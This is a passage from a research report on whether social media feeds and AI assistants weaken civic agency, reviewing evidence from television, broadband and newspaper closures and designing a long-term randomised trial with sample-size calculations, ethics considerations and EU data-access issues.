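Newspaper closures are directly relevant to the worry that feeds displace local information. Gentzkow describes Mondak's study of Pittsburgh in 1992, when a strike left the city without its newspapers for eight months. Compared with similar people in a nearby county that still had its papers, Pittsburgh residents knew less about the candidates and issues in their House race. They knew just as much about the presidential race, which they could follow on television.

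This result supports Gentzkow's account of how television reduced turnout, but the strike was temporary and Mondak compared only two areas. The result also concerns knowledge, so it does not show that people became less confident of their influence or stopped attending meetings.

People can also stop reading local papers that remain in business. Gentzkow cites research by George and Waldfogel, who found that educated readers bought fewer local papers in places where *The New York Times* expanded its distribution. In an early version of that work, turnout among educated voters fell in midterm elections but not in presidential ones.

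Giving individuals a newspaper seems to have less effect. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan randomly assigned free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* or *The Washington Times* before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. The subscriptions had no detectable effect on political knowledge, opinions or turnout that year, though voting records gave some evidence of higher turnout in 2006.

The experiment measured the effect of one more subscription in a state where the papers already existed. It couldn't show what happens when a whole town loses its paper, because residents who never subscribed may have heard the news from neighbours who did, and a council may behave differently when no reporter attends its meetings.

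The table summarises what the main comparisons between places measured.

| Medium and place | Effect on turnout | Other outcomes closest to civic agency |
|---|---|---|
| Television, United States (Gentzkow) | Down 2 points a decade in midterms | Less knowledge of House candidates |
| Broadband, Germany (Falck and colleagues) | Down in the West, no fall in the East | None |
| Broadband, Britain (Gavazza and colleagues) | Down in local elections | None for citizens, but lower council spending |
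| Broadband, Italy (Campante and colleagues) | Down until 2008, then largely reversed | More local protest groups |
| Entertainment television, Italy (Durante and colleagues) | No fall | Less interest and membership among those exposed young, more cynicism about politicians |

Other studies of this kind concern belief change. For example, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, used Fox News's uneven arrival on local cable systems to estimate that the channel raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. They also found an effect on turnout, but vote choice was their main subject.

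### What can go wrong when comparing places

Places that get a medium early may already be changing differently from places that get it later. Gentzkow's estimate of how much television lowered midterm turnout fell from 4.9 to 2 percentage points a decade after he adjusted for population, income and earlier turnout. Differences he could not measure might reduce the estimate further, but his comparisons of similar counties make it unlikely that they explain the whole effect.

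This problem gets worse over longer periods. Two counties may follow similar paths for four years and then diverge over the next twenty because a factory closes in one of them. Felton warns that these methods are most credible for short-term effects, which limits their use in research on slow ones.

A rollout can also change several things at once. Television brought entertainment, advertising and national news, and it displaced newspapers and radio. Gentzkow's estimate combines the effects of all these changes. Durante and colleagues could say more about the effect of entertainment because Mediaset broadcast so little else.

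The choice of comparison group can mislead researchers when places adopt a medium at different times. Suppose television lowers turnout by a further 0.2 points each year, and that it reaches county A in 1948 and county B in 1952. Between 1952 and 1956, turnout falls by 0.8 points in both counties, because television's effect is still growing in A. A researcher who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that television had no effect.

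Newer methods avoid this error by comparing each place only with places that do not yet have the medium. Gentzkow's study predates them, but he allowed the effect to grow each year, which solves the problem if the effect grows at the same steady rate everywhere. He also matched counties that had television before the end of the licence freeze with similar counties that did not, and compared the change in turnout over eight years. He again found a fall in turnout, about 50% larger in midterm elections.

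The newer methods also have a limit, because the comparison group runs out. Once every county had television, nobody could observe what another decade without it would have looked like, so estimates of the later effect depend on assumptions about how it changed over time. When Gentzkow allowed the effect to vary over time, his estimates of how long it would take to disappear ranged from 6 to 93 years. Even this unusually good natural experiment therefore provides little evidence about how long the effect lasted.

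Comparisons of places also miss effects that reach the whole country at once, although they include effects among neighbours and in local institutions. If television changed how national parties campaigned, it changed politics in counties without television too, and that shared change would cancel out of the comparison. The same would be true if feeds changed how members of parliament behave.

### Why chatbots leave few comparisons

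AI assistants became available to almost everyone with an internet connection at about the same time. Every county would then have the same number of years since arrival in Gentzkow's equation, so nobody could separate the assistants' effect from the effects of anything else that changed in those years, such as inflation or a new government.

Studies of television and broadband could separate access from choice because hills, licence freezes and telephone wires affected which places had access. Use of AI assistants also varies from place to place, but that variation is much less helpful. People in university towns, for example, may use assistants more because they are younger, richer or more interested in new technology, and any of these could itself affect civic agency.

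Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023, which meant researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries. Unlike a deactivation trial, a national ban affects friends and colleagues at the same time. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so a slow effect had had little time to build up, and four weeks would have been too short to reverse much of one.

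Some social media bans are longer. Indonesia began gradually deactivating children's accounts on high-risk platforms on 28 March 2026, according to People Matters' *Indonesia to restrict social media access for children under 16*. Platforms removed or deactivated more than 4.8 million suspected underage accounts in the first three months, Mathai reports in *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts*.

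Studying the ban could eventually show whether children who start using feeds later become more or less active citizens, which would be valuable given the Mediaset results. But the ban applies to the whole country, so no region without it can serve as a comparison. Comparing children just above and below the age limit would not help much, because a girl a month short of 16 loses only a month of access. Children who lose several years of access are several years younger and will reach adulthood under different political conditions. Older siblings and friends can also still show them posts, as Felton notes of age limits in general.

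Outages of AI assistants happen without warning and affect many people at once, so they are good for studying what users do when help disappears. A researcher might find, for example, that people abandon half-written complaints when a chatbot goes down. But an outage that lasts an afternoon can only show how much people rely on assistants that day, not how years of use have changed them.

Staged releases would be more useful if companies left more time between stages. When a company gives one region a new feature a month before another, comparing the two can show only the effect of an extra month's exposure. The American freeze on new television licences alone lasted three and a half years, and Gentzkow still needed data from thousands of counties to measure television's effect.

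## A study that could detect a slow loss of civic agency

Some companies have run randomised experiments on their users for a year or more, because a change that looks profitable after a month can drive people away later. These experiments concern music and advertising, but the same methods could reveal a slow change in civic agency.

### Company trials of slow responses

From June 2014 to April 2016, the internet radio service Pandora varied how many ads listeners heard between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company randomly assigned about 16 million listeners to one of nine levels of advertising, and another 18 million to a control group that heard the usual amount. Listeners stayed in the same group for all 21 months, and new listeners joined a group when they signed up.

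Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. A short trial would have missed most of this, because the effect grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% at the end. In a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening again took over a year to stabilise, while sales of ad-free subscriptions took less than six months. Efficacy and civic action could also change at different speeds.

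With a first-month effect of 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.07, the accumulation model described earlier gives a persistence (ρ) of about 0.71 a month and predicts that the effect should reach 95% of its ceiling in nine months. The actual response took longer, perhaps partly because Pandora phased in the new ad levels over six weeks. A civic study should therefore run long enough to observe the later effect instead of extrapolating from the first few months.

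At Pandora, the early estimate approximates listeners' immediate response to more ads, and the later growth reflects what they learned or how their habits changed. This interpretation holds only if the immediate response stays about the same, but the number of ads Pandora actually played varied with demand from advertisers.

Google found a cleaner way to separate the two. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see many poor ads in search results learn to ignore ads. Showing more ads immediately increases clicks because there is more to click on. The learned effect is much smaller, and seasonal changes or software updates can easily hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models.

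The solution was to add a post-period, in which both groups see the same version of the search page after months of seeing different ones. Any remaining difference in how often the two groups click must then come from their earlier experience. A pre-period, in which everyone sees the same version before the experiment starts, shows whether the groups were alike to begin with.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so Google also used a second group. Each day it showed the new version to a fresh random sample of browsers that normally got the old one. Both this sample and the browsers that had received the new version all along saw the same version that day, so comparing them reveals the learned effect so far. In ten such comparisons, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, consistent with the accumulation model. The studies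 usually lasted about three months. Google then cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years.

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to track how members' behaviour changed as they saw different ads in a feed. Some companies also measure the combined effect of many changes by keeping a holdout group that does not get the changes being tested. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes using Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on advertising. A similar group that never received engagement ranking would be very useful for research on civic agency.

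### What the study would change

The study could compare the ordinary version of either a feed or an AI assistant with an alternative. The alternative feed would rank insults and outrage lower and constructive posts higher, as in Stray and colleagues' trial, where re-ranking hardly changed how long people spent on the platforms. The alternative assistant would ask for the user's own view or first attempt before drafting something important, and explain how to do the task without help. It should do this for work emails and holiday plans as well as letters to the council, because political conversations are rare and people may form habits of delegation in other tasks.

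Participants should be adults who have just opened an account. Part of the effect may already have happened in established users, and the X trial suggests that changing their feeds might not reverse it. New users are not typical of all users, but researchers can observe any effect on them from the start.

For the first month, everyone would get the alternative version. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to three equal groups.

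| Group | Months 0 to 12 | Months 12 to 24 | Months 24 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Ordinary | Ordinary | Alternative |
| Late | Alternative | Ordinary | Alternative |
| Comparison | Alternative | Alternative | Alternative |

The late group serves the same purpose as Google's daily samples. Just after month 12, the early and late groups both have the ordinary version, so a difference between them reflects the early group's extra year of exposure. Staggered entry also helps separate the effect of longer exposure from the effects of events such as an election, because on any date the groups have had the ordinary version for different lengths of time.

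The last six months test whether people recover. If the ordinary version were like the imaginary feed described earlier, the early group's efficacy would be 0.071 SD below the comparison group's at month 24 and 0.052 SD below it at month 30. If ρ were 0.5 instead of 0.95, almost none of the gap would remain by month 30. The study could probably tell these two cases apart only if the effect at month 24 were fairly large.

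A separate part of the study would assign whole towns to one version of the service. Every user in half of the towns would keep the ordinary version, and every user in the other half would get the alternative for 24 months. Researchers would survey a sample of users in each town and some residents who don't use the service. Comparing towns would capture effects on neighbours and local institutions, which a trial that assigns individuals would miss.

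### What the study would measure

Participants assigned individually would answer surveys one month before the versions diverge and again at months 0, 6, 12, 13, 18, 23, 24, 25 and 30. The surveys at months 13 and 25 come soon after a switch, so they help separate the effect of the current version from what people retain from the previous one. Four surveys would be enough for the town comparison, with two at the start and two at months 23 and 24.

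The main outcome would be external efficacy, because discouraging content seems most likely to affect it and because it is harder to measure precisely than internal efficacy. The scale should have more than five answer options, since many people already choose the lowest one. Researchers would score internal efficacy separately and ask about opinions and vote choice, to see whether civic agency fell while beliefs stayed the same.

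At the start and at month 24, participants would take a short test on who makes local decisions and how to object to them. A random subset would also do the planning-notice task described earlier, with and without an assistant. These tests matter most in the assistant trial.

With participants' permission, researchers would link their survey responses to official turnout records, which would also cover people who stop answering surveys. Turnout would still be a weak test of harm. With about 15,000 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 1.2 percentage points if past voting explained 40% of the variation in turnout. But by the rough calculation used earlier for negative campaigning, a fall of 0.05 SD in efficacy would lower turnout by only 0.5 points.

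### How many people the study needs

A reasonable smallest effect of concern is 0.05 SD in external efficacy after 24 months. This is a judgement about what matters, and researchers should state it before they see any data. Halving it to 0.025 SD would quadruple the required sample.

The study should be large enough both to detect an effect of 0.05 SD and to rule out an effect that large if the true effect is zero. Ruling it out takes slightly more people than detecting it. For an 80% chance of ruling it out, 0.05 SD must equal 2.93 standard errors, which requires 2 × 2.93² / 0.05², or about 6,850 people per group.

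Some participants won't get the intended exposure. Pandora planned for the group assigned the most ads to hear four times as many as the group assigned the fewest, but the actual ratio was 1.8, partly because the company didn't always have an ad to play. Goli and colleagues therefore based their estimates on the average number of ads each group actually heard. If the civic study achieves 70% of the intended difference in exposure, because some people stop using the service or switch to another, an effect of 0.05 SD will appear as a difference of only 0.035 SD between the assigned groups.

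Asking the same questions twice at the start of the study and twice at the end partly makes up for this. If answers a month apart correlate at 0.68 and answers two years apart at 0.5, averaging the two final surveys and adjusting for the two initial ones cuts the required sample by 46%. The next row of the table assumes that half the participants drop out by month 24.

The last row is for the town comparison. People in the same town share a council and local news, so their answers resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. To account for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the number of people surveyed per town and ICC is the share of the variation that lies between towns. With 50 people per town and an ICC of 0.01, the multiplier is 1.49.

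| Allowance | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Full exposure, one survey, no dropout | 2 × 2.93² / 0.05² | 6,850 |
| 70% of the intended exposure | Divide by 0.7² | 14,000 |
| Two surveys at each end | Multiply by 0.54 | 7,600 |
| Half drop out | Divide by 0.5 | 15,200 |
| Whole towns assigned together | Multiply by 1.49 | 22,600 |

The individual trial would need 45,600 people in its three groups. The town comparison would need another 45,200, spread across about 450 towns. Even then, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the town-wide effect and the individual effect only if it were at least about 0.07 SD.

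Recruiting more people would not solve uneven dropout. Suppose 51% of the early group and 50% of the comparison group answer the final surveys. In the worst case, the early group's extra respondents all have its highest scores, and removing them lowers its average by 0.05 SD, as much as the smallest effect of concern. The real bias would probably be much smaller, but researchers should check. They could phone a random tenth of the people who stopped responding, offer them much higher payment for one last survey, and use their answers to represent the other dropouts.

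### What would count as harm, benefit or no effect

Equivalence testing can show that an effect is negligible, which a non-significant result alone cannot. It starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of concern, here 0.05 SD in either direction. Researchers then test separately whether the data rule out a fall or a rise of that size or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 SD, and researchers can conclude that any effect is too small to matter by their own standard.

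The table gives rules for comparing the early group with the comparison group at month 24, after adjusting for incomplete exposure. The examples assume the study achieves its planned standard error of 0.017 SD.

| Conclusion | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 95% interval entirely below zero | −0.05 (−0.083 to −0.017) |
| Benefit | 95% interval entirely above zero | +0.05 (+0.017 to +0.083) |
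| No meaningful effect | 90% interval entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | −0.01 (−0.038 to +0.018) |
| Uninformative | None of these | −0.03 (95% interval −0.063 to +0.003) |

If the true effect were a fall of 0.05 SD, the study would have an 83% chance of reporting harm. Estimates between about 0.022 and 0.033 SD in either direction would be uninformative. If three-quarters of participants dropped out instead of half, the chance of correctly concluding that there was no meaningful effect would fall from 80% to about a third. Researchers should also call the result uninformative if a follow-up of dropouts shows that their missing data could have reversed it.

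If a study is much more precise than planned, its result could satisfy two rules at once. For example, an interval from −0.03 to −0.01 SD would show a real fall that is too small to matter by the stated standard, and researchers should report it that way.

"Harm" here means that the ordinary feed leaves people with less efficacy than a realistic alternative would. This difference could arise because the ordinary feed discouraged people or because the alternative encouraged them. Either finding would help a company choose between the two, but neither would show how people would have fared without the service.

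A fall in external efficacy may also mean that people have become more realistic. On average, the groups in the individual trial face the same councils, so a difference between them cannot come from councils getting worse, but one group may judge its councils more accurately. Researchers could ask participants how often their council answers letters, then compare their estimates with the council's records. If the early group had lower efficacy and more accurate estimates, they might have learned something true from the feed. If their estimates were too pessimistic, or if they also did worse on the planning task, the case for harm would be much stronger.

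### Thirty months in practice

At $10 per survey, payments to participants would come to at most about $6.4 million. Staff, software and following up with dropouts would add to that, and testing both a feed and an assistant would roughly double the total.

AI companies replace their models so often that an assistant available in the first month may be obsolete by the end of the study. Keeping participants on an old model would make them leave, and the results would describe a product that nobody uses. The company should give new models to all groups on the same day and vary only the added instructions. If an update changed the effect, comparing early and late entrants could help reveal it. But the study would estimate the average effect of a changing product, which might differ from the effect of the next model. For feeds, the company should log every change to the ranking so that researchers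 can tell whether the comparison group's feed stayed ordinary.

Participants should know that the service has different versions, that theirs may change and that the study concerns public life as well as technology. Telling them that researchers suspect a loss of political confidence could influence their answers, so researchers should wait until the end of the study to explain this. An independent board could examine the results at month 12 and stop the study if it found strong evidence of serious harm.

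Studying whole towns is harder to justify ethically, because the company would change the service for people who never agreed to take part. The concern is mainly about the alternative version, since residents would have received the ordinary one anyway. Public notice, an easy way to opt out and approval from an ethics committee seem like minimum conditions. Town councils should also have a say, since the study concerns how residents deal with them.

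Nobody in this study would have to give up a useful tool, but the study could not measure the effect of having an AI assistant versus not having one. Researchers could study that by offering a free subscription to people who rarely use assistants, with half getting it immediately and the other half six months later. But if the offer raised regular use by only 20 percentage points, the sample would have to be about twelve times as large as it would if participants got 70% of the intended exposure. Paying people to wait would increase the difference in use between the groups, but it might deprive someone of help with an urgent letter about her benefits.

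### Getting data and cooperation from companies

The individual trial could go ahead without a company's help. Researchers have built their own chatbot platforms and changed feeds with browser extensions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), for example, used an extension to hide 82% of the ads that some Facebook users would have seen. Even with only two groups, an experiment with their 1,810 participants could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 SD or more. Extensions also usually miss phone use. Changing the service for a whole town would require the company's help.

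The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers some access to data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data. Article 40(4) covers internal data, but only for "vetted" researchers. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), these researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or how platforms reduce them, and publish their results free of charge. Systemic risks include effects on elections and civic discourse, so a study of civic agency should have a reasonable case for access.

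The vetting process opened in October 2025 but has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that regulators had still approved none four months later. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, makes the final decision.

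Weller's account conflicts with *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, in which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's press release describes a request for data, so Weller is probably correct.

Researchers also have trouble accessing public data. The Commission fined X for failing to comply with the DSA. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for transparency and researcher access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data, according to Gardener's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to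 social media data* (2026).

The DSA covers AI assistants only in part and has no separate category for them. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, with extra duties that apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, though this remains unsettled. Researchers may therefore be able to request data on someone who asks ChatGPT to find a planning deadline, but not on someone who asks it to draft a planning objection.

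Even with full access to data, researchers could not require a company to run an experiment or let them survey its users. Researchers have asked for data on the experiments that platforms already run. These data could reveal existing holdout groups, but researchers would still need the company's help to ask people in those groups about political efficacy. Geography is another obstacle, because the DSA concerns risks in the EU, while many turnout studies use American voter records.

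### Cheaper options

Surveying an existing holdout group would be by far the cheapest way to look for an effect that had built up over years. If a company had kept a random group off engagement ranking for three years, researchers would need about 6,850 responses from that group and as many from ordinary users, which would cost $137,000 at $10 each. One survey could not show how the effect had developed. People who disliked their version might also have left the platform, so the researchers would have to contact everyone the company originally assigned, including those who left.

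Adding questions to national panels would cost even less per person and require no permission from a technology company. The Dutch LISS panel and Britain's Understanding Society, which already cover efficacy, could ask every year which feeds and assistants people use, which civic tasks they hand over to these tools, and whether they could do those tasks alone. This would take a few minutes of interview time and give researchers several years of data.

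These panels would show whether civic agency was falling, and among whom, but they would be weak evidence about the cause. With 2,500 heavy users and 2,500 light users, and a correlation of 0.5 between the first and last surveys, a panel could reliably detect a difference of 0.07 SD between the groups. But the difference might come from who chooses to use feeds heavily. This kind of selection can badly distort estimates, as it did in data from Pandora. An experiment there estimated that each extra ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%. When Goli and colleagues used only the 18 million listeners in the control group, a simple comparison gave 3.5%, adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening gave 6.3%, and a more elaborate method gave 11.5%.

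Researchers could also recontact people from finished trials. Stray and colleagues' participants spent months with randomly assigned feeds, so a difference in efficacy between the groups a year or two later would be evidence of a lasting effect. But with so few people left from the original sample, researchers could detect only a large effect. Including efficacy questions from the start of the next trial would add about a minute to each survey.
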